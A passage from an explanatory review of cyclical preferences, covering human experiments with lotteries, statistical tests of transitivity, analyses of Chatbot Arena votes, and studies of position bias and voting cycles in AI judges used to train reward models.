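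Birnbaum's solution is to present every pair twice within a short session and assume that real preferences stay fixed during it. If a person makes a mistake with probability e on each choice, the two choices disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. Each pair can have its own error rate. Given these rates, researchers can use the combinations of choices that a person repeats within a session to estimate how often the person's real preferences follow each ranking or cycle.

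Birnbaum used lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had built to produce cycles. In one set, each lottery pays one of three equally likely amounts in pounds:

| Lottery | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 |

If the lotteries pay out independently, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

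In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, 100 people chose between lotteries in 11 such sets, making each choice twice. With X, Y and Z, 59% of people chose in a cycle the first time and 60% the second. In the other ten sets, the figure ranged from 4% to 35%. Fixed Bradley-Terry scores can't produce cycles more than 25% of the time, and rankings redrawn at random before each choice can't produce them more than a third of the time. The results for X, Y and Z exceed both limits. But only 26% of people chose in the same cycle both times, and the most common cycle ran in the opposite direction to the one that inspired the design, so the reasoning behind the design doesn't explain most of the cycles.

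Birnbaum reanalyzed the 11 sets and estimated that about 11% of the underlying preference patterns were cycles in the expected direction and 18% in the opposite direction. Group data could not show whether a few people had cyclical preferences most of the time or many people had them occasionally.

To test whether individual people have cyclical preferences, Birnbaum had 24 students make each choice in the four sets with the most cycles 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He excluded two students who answered more or less at random. Of the other 22, seven showed significant evidence of cyclical preferences at least some of the time. Among these seven, the estimated share of cases with a cycle ranged from 8% to 95%, and the choices of the student at 95% fitted the rule of picking the likelier winner. Most students had no cycles, and for 20 of the 22 the most common pattern was an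 ordinary ranking.

Preferences also changed over time. One student mostly avoided the cycle at first, then followed it without exception in the last eight sessions. Over all 30 sessions, this student's shares sum to between 1.5 and 1.8 in each set of lotteries, so the triangle test does not detect the cycle. Three of the seven students with significant cycles passed the triangle test. For 21 of the 22 students, choices differed more between sessions that were further apart. This is evidence against the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test that a person's repeated choices are independent.

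Cycles were much more common in some experiments than in others. For X, Y and Z, Birnbaum estimates that the most common cycle accounted for 51% of preference patterns among Butler and Pogrebna's participants but only 2% among the students. Birnbaum's lotteries all depended on the colour of one marble, instead of paying out independently, which may explain part of the difference. The error model fitted three students' choices poorly, including those of the student who switched to the cycle, although that student's last eight sessions leave little doubt that their preferences had become cyclical.

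### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses this to look for cyclical preferences without assuming a particular pattern of errors.

Suppose a person chooses A over B on a share p of trials. Let F_A(t) be the proportion of the choices for A that take at most t seconds, and F_B(t) the same for B. The method concludes that the person prefers A if, for every t,

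p × F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_B(t).

In other words, among the choices made within any given time limit, the person chose A at least as often as B. If someone chooses A on 60% of trials but their fastest choices are all for B, the method is inconclusive, because a few strong preferences for B might outweigh many weak ones for A.

To see why the rule works, let s be the strength of the person's preference on a given trial, positive when it favours A and negative when it favours B. Its average is

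∫₀^∞ [P(s > z) − P(s < −z)] dz.

Since stronger preferences mean faster choices, the condition on response times ensures that the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average preference favours A. If each momentary preference is the difference between two momentary values, then each average preference is the difference between two average values, and the average preferences cannot form a cycle. Changing rankings of this kind therefore can't pass the test on every step of a cycle, even when they produce cyclical majorities, as in the campus example.

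Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets on gambles. In one, 60 people chose one gamble from each of 20 pairs, 12 times in each of four conditions. In the other, 30 people in a brain scanner chose one gamble from each of ten pairs, 20 times. The researchers looked at every loop of three or more gambles in which the method could determine the preference at each step.

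| Result, averaged over people | 60-person data | 30-person data |
|---|---|---|
| Loops with every preference determined | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that were cyclical | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all majority cycles confirmed as preferences | 19% | 40% |

The method could not determine at least one step in each of the remaining majority cycles, so those cycles could reflect either noise or cyclical preferences. The confirmed cycles often involved a series of small trade-offs, as Tversky's did.

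The method assumes that equally strong preferences for A and for B take equally long to act on. If people read a prize faster than a chance of winning, a quick choice based on the prize might not reflect a strong preference. The proof also assumes that the choice shares and response times are known exactly, but 12 or 20 repetitions give only estimates, so some of the confirmed cycles may be due to sampling error. Still, the study adds to the evidence for cyclical preferences because it doesn't depend on an error model like Birnbaum's or on the fitted curves of Ranyard and colleagues.

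### From gambles to written answers

Cycles also appear in choices other than gambles for money. In a second experiment, Tversky asked 36 students to choose between college applicants, whose profiles showed percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Fifteen students showed the expected pattern, and Tversky gave them new profiles with gaps chosen to suit their earlier choices. About 31% of their triples were cyclical, compared with the 20% that noisy choices without an underlying cycle would have produced. When interviewed, none of the students had noticed that their choices were cyclical, and some firmly denied that this was possible.

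Choosing between applicants is closer to choosing between chatbot answers, but answers don't come with bar charts of their accuracy and clarity. Tversky expected people who see options one at a time to be more likely to judge each as a whole, which produces a ranking. He expected people who see one attribute at a time to be more likely to compare the options on each attribute, which can produce a cycle. Reading one answer and then the other resembles seeing options one at a time, but instructions to compare two answers on accuracy, then clarity, then tone would move voters towards comparing attribute by attribute. A developer who wanted to avoid cycles could ask voters to rate each answer separately.

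The proportions found with gambles, such as seven people in 22, are a poor guide to how often people have cyclical preferences about text, because the researchers chose options in which one attribute improved in small steps while another got worse. A chatbot's answers to a prompt usually won't follow this pattern, though answers that differ in length may be an exception. Tversky describes a buyer who starts with a car at $2,089 and keeps adding optional extras that each seem worth the price, until the car costs $2,593 and the buyer would rather have the plain one. Similarly, a reader might prefer each answer to a version with one less detail, yet prefer the shortest answer to the longest.

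Testing this would require the same person to vote on the same pairs of answers many times. Repetitions could go unnoticed in the gamble experiments because one gamble looks much like another, but a reader is likely to recognise a paragraph and may repeat their earlier vote from memory. This would make preferences look more consistent over time than they are, and could make an early mistake look like a stable cycle. Longer gaps between votes would reduce the problem but give the reader's preferences more time to change.

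## Records of human votes on chatbot answers

To find a cycle among the answers to one prompt, a researcher needs at least three answers and enough votes on every pair to rule out chance. Public preference data rarely meet both conditions. Many data sets contain only one vote on one pair of answers per prompt, so they cannot show a cycle even if people's preferences contain one.

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Because each prompt gets only one vote, researchers can look for preference cycles between chatbots by pooling prompts, but not between individual answers. Bakshi and colleagues describe three other public datasets with different designs.

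| Data set | What each person judged | Where a cycle could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Two answers to the person's own prompt | Between chatbots |
| PRISM | Up to four answers to the person's own prompt, each rated from 1 to 100 | Between chatbots |
| MultiPref | Two answers, with four people judging each pair | Between chatbots |
| summarize-from-feedback | Two summaries of the same post, with about eight comparisons per post | Between individual summaries, in principle |

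In PRISM, 1,396 people rated answers with a slider, so one person's ratings cannot contain a cycle, as in the election surveys.

MultiPref pairs answers from six chatbots in every combination, and two crowdworkers and two experts judge each pair. Four votes are weak evidence about a single pair of answers, because four coin tosses split 3–1 or 4–0 in 62.5% of cases. Pooling votes across prompts gives about 2,000 for each pair of different chatbots, which is enough to detect a cycle unless its majorities are narrow.

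Only summarize-from-feedback has many comparisons of texts written for the same input. It contains 177,467 usable comparisons of summaries of 21,462 posts, mostly from Reddit, or about eight per post. Even if all eight compared the same three summaries, each pair would get fewer than three votes on average, too few to establish a cycle for any one post. A researcher could instead count cycles across thousands of posts. With one vote per pair, fixed Bradley-Terry scores produce cycles at most 25% of the time, so a higher rate would be evidence against fixed scores. Bakshi and colleagues used these datasets but did not look for cycles.

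### How many votes it takes to confirm a ranking

Most statistical tests of transitivity assume that preferences are transitive and look for evidence against it, which they may fail to find simply because there are too few votes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails. A researcher can reject that assumption only with strong evidence that some ranking agrees with every majority.

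Suppose a pair receives n votes, and a share x of them goes to one answer. The evidence that the pair is not tied is

D = 2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))],

which is zero at 50% and grows as the vote becomes more lopsided. Now suppose the observed majorities rank three answers A, B, C. The true majorities could still form a cycle in two ways. Either the result between A and C is wrong, or the results between A and B and between B and C are both wrong. The test statistic is therefore the smaller of D(A, C) and D(A, B) + D(B, C). With more than three answers, it is the smallest such value over all sets of three.

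If the statistic exceeds 4.23, the researcher can conclude that a majority ranking exists, with a 5% risk of error. Toyoda proves that this threshold works for any number of answers, provided each pair has many votes. A reward model may still learn a different ranking, as it does in the five-voter example.

If every pair splits 60–40 in line with the ranking, the statistic reaches the threshold of 4.23 at 106 votes per pair. If every pair splits 55–45, it takes 423. Because of sampling error, a researcher who collected that many votes would reach the threshold only about half the time. For three answers, an 80% chance of reaching it requires roughly 210 votes per pair in the 60–40 case and 840 in the 55–45 case, or about 630 and 2,500 votes per prompt. With three or fewer votes per pair, the statistic cannot reach 4.23 even if the votes on each pair are unanimous.

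Toyoda simulated the test with 3, 10 and 15 options and between 100 and 900 votes per pair. In the hardest case, where two pairs were exact ties, the test wrongly confirmed a ranking about 5% of the time. When the options included a cycle with 60% majorities, it never confirmed a ranking in 2,000 runs per setting. The test requires the same number of independent votes on every pair, but Arena's vote counts vary widely from pair to pair. Toyoda leaves uneven data for future work.

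### Near-copies on Chatbot Arena

The product rule is easier to test on Arena votes, because Bradley-Terry scores predict how often one chatbot should beat another. Bakshi and colleagues compared these predictions with 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They dropped ties and kept the 2,650 pairs that still had at least 50 votes.

Before looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs by how the two chatbots were related. Some were versions of one model, such as the March and June releases of GPT-4. Others were different sizes of one generation, different generations from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

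log-odds of i beating j = k × (score of i − score of j),

with k fixed at 1 for unrelated pairs. If k is above 1, votes are more lopsided than the scores imply, which Bakshi and colleagues call more decisive.

The estimate of k was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other pairs from one lab (1.01 to 1.19). The researchers calculated these intervals by resampling whole model families. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% of votes into 57%, and a predicted 70% into 76%.

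Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes. Their results against chatbots they both faced imply a win rate of only 60.3%. With that many votes, sampling error is about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Choice theorists predicted this pattern long before chatbots. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The axiom implies that each option has a single score, and the product rule follows. The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares them on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more reliably than its overall appeal would suggest. The choice between either recording and a different kind of music is largely a matter of taste.

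Thurstone's model makes the argument precise. Suppose a voter's momentary liking for an answer is its score plus a random deviation, and that all deviations have variance σ². If the deviations for two answers have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Near-copies share many quirks that a voter may happen to like or dislike, so ρ is high, most of the randomness cancels, and the same score gap produces a larger majority. If unrelated chatbots have correlation ρ₀, then

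k = √[(1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ)].

With ρ₀ = 0, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions of one model.

None of this requires a cycle, because k is positive and the chatbot with the higher score therefore always wins the majority. Suppose A and B are versions of one model with scores of 0.6 and 0.1, and C is an unrelated chatbot with a score of 0. With k = 1.37 for the related pair, A gets 66.5% of votes against B and 64.6% against C, while B gets 52.5% against C. A wins by more against the second-best chatbot than against the worst, which violates both strong stochastic transitivity and the product rule. The ranking A, B, C still agrees with all three majorities.

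### Checks, replication and correction

Other explanations are possible. Voters may treat ties differently when two answers are alike, and Arena shows newly launched chatbots more often, frequently against their predecessors. Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis under many alternative choices, and also on a separate release of votes from April to July 2025.

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
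|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| A new score for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks after launch dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Programming prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Doubtful family labels dropped | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| 2025 votes | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

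Every estimate is above 1, though the estimate for versions depends heavily on how ties are treated. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated chatbots. As a check on launch timing, the researchers looked at unrelated chatbots released within two weeks of each other and found a multiplier of 0.99.

The replication is weaker evidence than the original. It had about a thirteenth as many votes, and although its three multipliers differ from 1 when tested together (p = 0.004), each is imprecise on its own. The newer release did include the text of the answers, so the researchers could measure similarity directly. Votes were 1.12 times as decisive for each standard deviation increase in similarity of wording, and family labels added almost nothing once the model included wording. In an overlapping release from 2024, similarity of formatting was the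 best single predictor of decisiveness, and family labels still improved the predictions. In both releases, similarity of wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning did.

Correcting for relatedness has little effect on the leaderboard. Scores changed by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no two versions or sizes of one model swapped places. About 89% of votes compare unrelated chatbots, so those votes largely determine the order. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 votes directly comparing the two versions were enough to estimate the new one's win rate to within 3 percentage points. Scores based on votes against other chatbots stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes the lab collected.

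Bakshi and colleagues also tested how well the corrected model predicted votes it had not seen. The Bradley-Terry model, with ties as a third outcome, had a loss of about 1.05 per vote. On a random fifth of the 2024 votes, the correction lowered this loss by 0.001, almost entirely by improving predictions of ties. When votes between related chatbots did not end in a tie, predictions from plain scores were about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale. Correcting decisiveness alone roughly halved this error. When they applied the correction to newer chatbots without refitting it, they could not establish that it improved head-to-head predictions.

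More flexible models, including a general preference model, which can represent cycles, lowered the loss by at most 0.0002 per vote compared with plain scores. They did worse than plain scores on pairs of chatbots absent from training. For comparison, a perfect model of the even cycle with two-thirds majorities would lower the loss by 0.057. If strong cycles between chatbots were common on Arena, a model that can represent them should have lowered the loss much more. Weak or rare cycles could still exist, since such a model might fail to learn them from noisy votes.

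### Circular votes and observed cycles

Xing measured the circular part of Arena votes directly, using an earlier release of 57,477 votes. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. The circular part accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by votes. To find out how much of this could be chance, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores and used them to simulate 2,000 sets of votes. The simulated sets had an average circular share of 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2%.

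The votes therefore do depart from the product rule, but only slightly. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that single scores increase the loss by 0.0013 bits per vote, or about 0.0009 in the units used above. This is roughly a sixtieth of the increase in the even cycle. Votes can also have a circular part without a majority cycle, as in the example with two related chatbots and one unrelated one.

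Xing's explanation is that voters miss differences that take effort to notice. Bakshi and colleagues object that, if so, votes should be less decisive when two answers are hard to tell apart, but votes on near-copies are more decisive. Xing accepts that the data do not establish the cause and that pooling prompts and voters can itself produce a circular part.

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) wanted an algorithm that finds the best model without paying for unnecessary comparisons. To learn what they could assume about the votes, they looked for majority cycles in seven sets of votes on chatbots, image generators and video generators. Every set had a majority winner.

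Majority votes did not always give a consistent ranking below the winner. They fully ranked five chatbots on Arena's text leaderboard, and those votes satisfied moderate but not strong stochastic transitivity. On questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three. Among eight image generators on Arena, three formed a cycle with majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%. Two other sets, one from an older Arena release and one of video generators, violated weak stochastic transitivity under a definition that also counts some ties as violations.

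Gharat and colleagues report these cycles without testing whether chance could explain them. Distinguishing a 51% majority from a tie at the usual 5% level takes about 9,600 votes on a pair, and a 52% majority takes about 2,400. In the older Arena release, the researchers required only one vote per pair. The text result is also limited. It covers only five chatbots, which form ten sets of three, and the researchers chose them because their prices were public.

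The same analysis also bears on the Borda count, which ranks models by average win rate. In six of the seven sets, at least one model beat another head to head without having a higher average win rate. The five text chatbots formed no cycle, but DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3 without having the higher average. Ranking by average win rate can thus conflict with individual majorities even when there is no cycle, as it did in the election surveys. In the image-generator cycle, one model beat another with 51% of votes but had the lower average. These differences may also be due to chance.

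### What votes between two answers leave out

Even unlimited votes on every pair of answers would not fully reveal people's preferences. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* for a version of Thurstone's model in which people's likings for different answers can be correlated. With three or more answers, infinitely many patterns of correlation produce exactly the same win rates.

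In the simplest case, three answers have equal average appeal, and every pair splits 50–50 however people's opinions of the answers are correlated. If people instead choose the best of all three, and their opinions of the answers are independent and equally variable, each answer gets a third of the choices. If two of the answers are near-copies that people like or dislike together, those two share half the choices and the third gets the other half. Debreu's objection to Luce's axiom is often told with two red buses that differ only in their maker and one blue bus. The axiom wrongly implies that adding the second red bus raises the red share from half to two thirds.

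Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the correlations, and they give an efficient method. In tests on ratings of sushi, jokes and films, its predictions were only modestly better than those of single scores, but it was more useful for choosing a menu. When the task was to choose the best two kinds of sushi, the model with independent preferences picked two kinds of tuna, while the model trained on best-of-three choices picked one tuna and sea urchin, which appeals to different people. Like single scores, this model cannot produce majority cycles, because the answer with the higher average always wins a pairwise vote. The proof explains why Bakshi and colleagues needed outside information about model families, since Arena votes alone cannot identify the full pattern of correlations.

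Pairwise votes also don't show how people divide into groups. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) construct two populations that rank six chatbots. In the first, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups have ten different rankings. Every pair splits 60–40 in both populations, so Bradley-Terry scores give the same ranking from a to f. The top three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three chatbots that 40% of people like least.

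Haghtalab and colleagues adapt local stability, which Aziz and colleagues proposed in 2017 for elected committees, to rule out such results. The top k chatbots on a leaderboard are locally stable if no other chatbot is preferred to all k of them by more than 1/k of people. For the top three, the limit is a third, so the top three in the example of the divided population are not locally stable. The majorities in this example contain no cycle, and even a model that predicted every pair perfectly would not reveal the problem.

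To see whether this could happen in practice, the researchers used 140,000 Arena votes to create simulated users. They ranked the top 20 chatbots separately for each of 20 kinds of prompt and had each user roughly follow one of those rankings. Bradley-Terry rankings violated local stability for the top four and top five when users stayed close to the ranking for their kind of prompt, but not when users varied widely. The simulation assumes that people divide by type of prompt, so it is evidence of what could happen on Arena rather than a finding about its actual voters. The researchers' alternative method had no violations, but it requires choosing which comparisons each user sees, so developers cannot apply it to votes they already have.

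### From chatbots to single answers

A leaderboard score averages a chatbot's performance over many prompts, but a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Averaging over prompts can violate the product rule even if giving each answer a single score perfectly predicts the votes on every prompt.

Suppose half of all prompts ask for code and half for stories. Chatbots A and B are versions of one model, and C is unrelated. On code, A scores 2.25 points higher than C, and B scores 1.75 points higher. On stories, A scores 1.75 points lower than C, and B scores 2.25 points lower. A gets 62.2% of the votes against B on every prompt. Averaged over prompts, A wins 52.6% of votes against C and B wins 47.4%. From these two averages, the product rule predicts that A beats B only 55% of the time. A's actual margin over B is more than twice the predicted margin, even though the votes on each prompt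 fit the Bradley-Terry model.

Averaging over prompts can create cycles in the same way. If the three groups in the earlier example of a divided population were types of prompt instead of groups of people, three chatbots would beat each other in a cycle with 53.3% majorities, even though every prompt had a consistent ranking. Averaging can also hide cycles. If A, B and C form a cycle with equal margins on half the prompts and the reverse cycle with the same margins on the other half, every pair splits 50–50 overall. The presence or absence of a cycle on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about whether there are cycles among single answers.

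Bakshi and colleagues tried to separate the two levels. When they divided the 2025 prompts into 20 topics and gave each chatbot a separate score for each topic, the multipliers did not fall. But prompts within a topic still differ, and Arena has only one vote on each prompt, so the researchers had four AI judges choose the best of two or three answers to each of 200 prompts. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of the first raised the odds of choosing the second answer over the first by about 10% across the pooled prompts. Within single prompts, the estimated increase was about 3%, and the interval included zero. Only two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Differences between prompts may therefore account for much of the pooled result.

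The closest evidence about reward models comes from summarize-from-feedback, a data set in which people compared summaries of the same post. Two summaries by the same model are the natural equivalent of near-copies. Over the whole data set, votes between them were 1.17 times as decisive as votes between a human summary and a model's, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.24. But when analysed separately, the estimates were lower, at 1.02 for the training part and 1.08 for the validation part, and both intervals included 1. Votes were also less decisive for summaries with similar meanings, the opposite of the pattern on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether reward models misjudge near-copies as leaderboards do.

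## Tests of AI judges, and of removing cycles from training data

Many of the votes used to train reward models now come from AI judges. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the series of single-score models described earlier, Liu and colleagues used human checks only in an early stage that covered about 1 million pairs. Language models and reward models then sorted tens of millions more pairs without human help. If an AI judge's votes form cycles, a reward model trained on them will make the errors calculated above.

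AI judges are also easier to test than people, because a language model can start every comparison with no memory of earlier votes. Researchers can therefore show it each pair many times. They can also swap the order of the two answers, which matters because many AI judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

This position bias can create a cycle on its own. Suppose a judge always votes for the answer it sees first. If a researcher shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the votes form a cycle regardless of the answers' content. Asking about each pair in both orders exposes the bias, because the judge's vote flips when the order is reversed. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders for all three pairs and the cycle remains, position bias cannot explain it.

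### How often AI judges vote in cycles

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ran this check on 20 chatbots' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline chatbot. The researchers showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the results.

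The first test used four sets of three chatbots. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a cycle when the chatbots differed widely in quality, and 8.5% did when all three were close in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every set, compared with the 25% expected if the judge picked winners at random.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did so badly largely because of position bias. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. GPT-4-Turbo was steadier, and most of its cycles came from instructions where the order mattered, but some cycles remained where all three verdicts stayed the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge applies several criteria at once, as in the earlier example of the three universities. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before voting reduced its position bias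 but produced more cycles.

When the researchers pooled the votes across instructions, no three chatbots formed a cycle, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. They ranked the chatbots 20 times, using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% kept the same place throughout. If the votes exactly followed a single score for each chatbot, every baseline would give the same order. But the order can change without cyclical votes on single prompts, because pooling prompts can break the product rule by itself and chance can swap two closely matched chatbots.

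Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results, which gives the same ranking as a Borda count when all pairs get equal numbers of votes. After a correction for answer length, their ranking differed from Chatbot Arena's on 13 of the 190 pairs of chatbots, compared with 17 for AlpacaEval's own method.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on long answers to questions, drawn mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Each judge voted three times on each pair, and the majority counted. The rates of transitivity violations were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are not on the same scale as those of Xu and colleagues, because the test covered a triple only when its first two majority choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Choosing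 at random would turn half of these chains into cycles. The paper does not report how many triples were tested.

Position bias was measured separately from the cycles, so some of these cycles may come from it. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama at predicting human votes by about 2 percentage points and barely changed GPT-4o's. Accuracy is a weak measure of position bias, since a judge can change many of its votes and still be right just as often.

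Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. Each judge voted on every pair three times for each of four criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Depending on the judge and criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, and 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle. In 8 of the 16 combinations of judge and criterion, most articles had at least one cycle, although Gupta and Kumar describe most articles as free of them.

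The low and high percentages are compatible because eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 2% means about one cycle per article. A few articles had far more than their share. When Mistral Small judged coherence, 17 of the 56 triples for one article were cyclical, and this article accounted for about a quarter of the cycles across all 30 articles. A single vote can make six triples cyclical if the worst of eight summaries beats the best and every other vote fits the ranking. Gupta and Kumar do not report swapping the order of the summaries, and their total of 40,320 votes is too low to include both orders, so position bias may explain some of the cycles.

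*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68%, for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is a percentage of answers instead of triples. An answer counts if it belongs to a group in which a chain of votes leads from every answer to every other. If seven answers fit a ranking perfectly except that the last beats the first, only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclical, but all seven answers count.

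Yu and colleagues also record a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, and they treat a tie as a vote in both directions. If A beats C and B ties with both, all three answers count as cyclical, even though the only clear vote is consistent with a ranking.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each problem and found at least one cycle among the votes on 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. Ten answers form 120 triples, any of which could be a cycle, so deciding each comparison by coin toss would almost always produce at least one.

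| Study | Judge | What the figure counts | Result | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Cyclical triples | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Cyclical triples | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four judges | Cyclical triples | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Three judges | Chains that close into a cycle | 4.7–15.3% | 50% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Answers in a cyclical group | 68% | 96% |
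| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sets of ten answers with a cycle | 38% and 64% | nearly 100% |

Every judge except GPT-3.5-Turbo did much better than chance. Most of these judges date from 2023 to 2025, and current models may vote more consistently.

### One ranking with noise, or several rankings

A judge that follows a single ranking can still vote in cycles if it makes random mistakes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation for cycles on seven language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared pairs from four sets of 50 items, choosing which of two American cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. Only the first two questions have correct answers. The car dilemmas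 come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each set repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

The test covers every model in which each item has one score, independent noise is added to it, and the item with the higher total wins. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model are examples. All such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so the researchers measured how far the votes fell short of it. They ranked the items by average win rate, took every triple i, j, k in that order, and averaged

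max(0, max(p(i, j), p(j, k)) − p(i, k)).

Some shortfall will appear by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts a pair's win rate from the difference between the two items' average win rates. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell. They then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of votes and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than a single ranking with independent noise could produce. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when the researchers repeated the test within each wording and order, so neither position bias nor a mixture of prompts can explain it. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points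 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

Votes can fail this test without forming a cycle, and the measure can also miss cycles. In the earlier example, the ten voters' majorities form a cycle, but the order by average win rate is A, C, B, and the shortfall is zero.

The labels are a possible weak point in the experiment. Each model answered by naming a letter that stood for an item. According to the published procedure, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair and kept them for every repeat. If a model favours some letters over others, the repeats would not average out this bias, and it could look like a violation. Chawla and colleagues mention that one could check for this, but concentrated on wording and order.

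They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each vote, the model picks ranking k with probability π_k. It then either tosses a coin, with probability α_k, or applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores r_k in that ranking:

P(i beats j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(r_k(i) − r_k(j))].

Each ranking is consistent, but the mixture can produce cycles, like the earlier population made up of three groups with different tastes.

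Adding rankings to the model never worsens its fit to the same votes, so the researchers tested predictions instead. They hid every vote on a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden win rates. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking in most cases. It helped most on half-lives and the Moral Machine and made little difference on jokes and city populations.

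A mixture of rankings cannot be the whole explanation. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced a single ranking, yet the votes in all eight, including those of Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, failed the test against a single ranking. Another possible cause is correlated noise, which makes votes between near-copies more lopsided. Chawla and colleagues accept that their model cannot distinguish it from a mixture of rankings.

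Several rankings do not always reflect several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st out of 50 in its main ranking and third in two others that together account for 41% of the mixture. City populations have a true order, so any cycle that results from these rankings is a mistake.

### The human Moral Machine votes

Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to human votes on the Moral Machine dilemmas and found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the votes, spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Among the language models, Gemma 4 31B matches this ranking most closely. The second, with 26% of the votes, roughly reverses the largest, sparing doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The third, with the remaining 15%, has no clear relation to Gemma's ranking.

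If this is right, a reward model trained on the pooled votes would average conflicting moral views, which is a case of hidden context. The evidence is weaker than for the language models, however, because Chawla and colleagues published results for the single-ranking test and the hidden-pair predictions only for those models.

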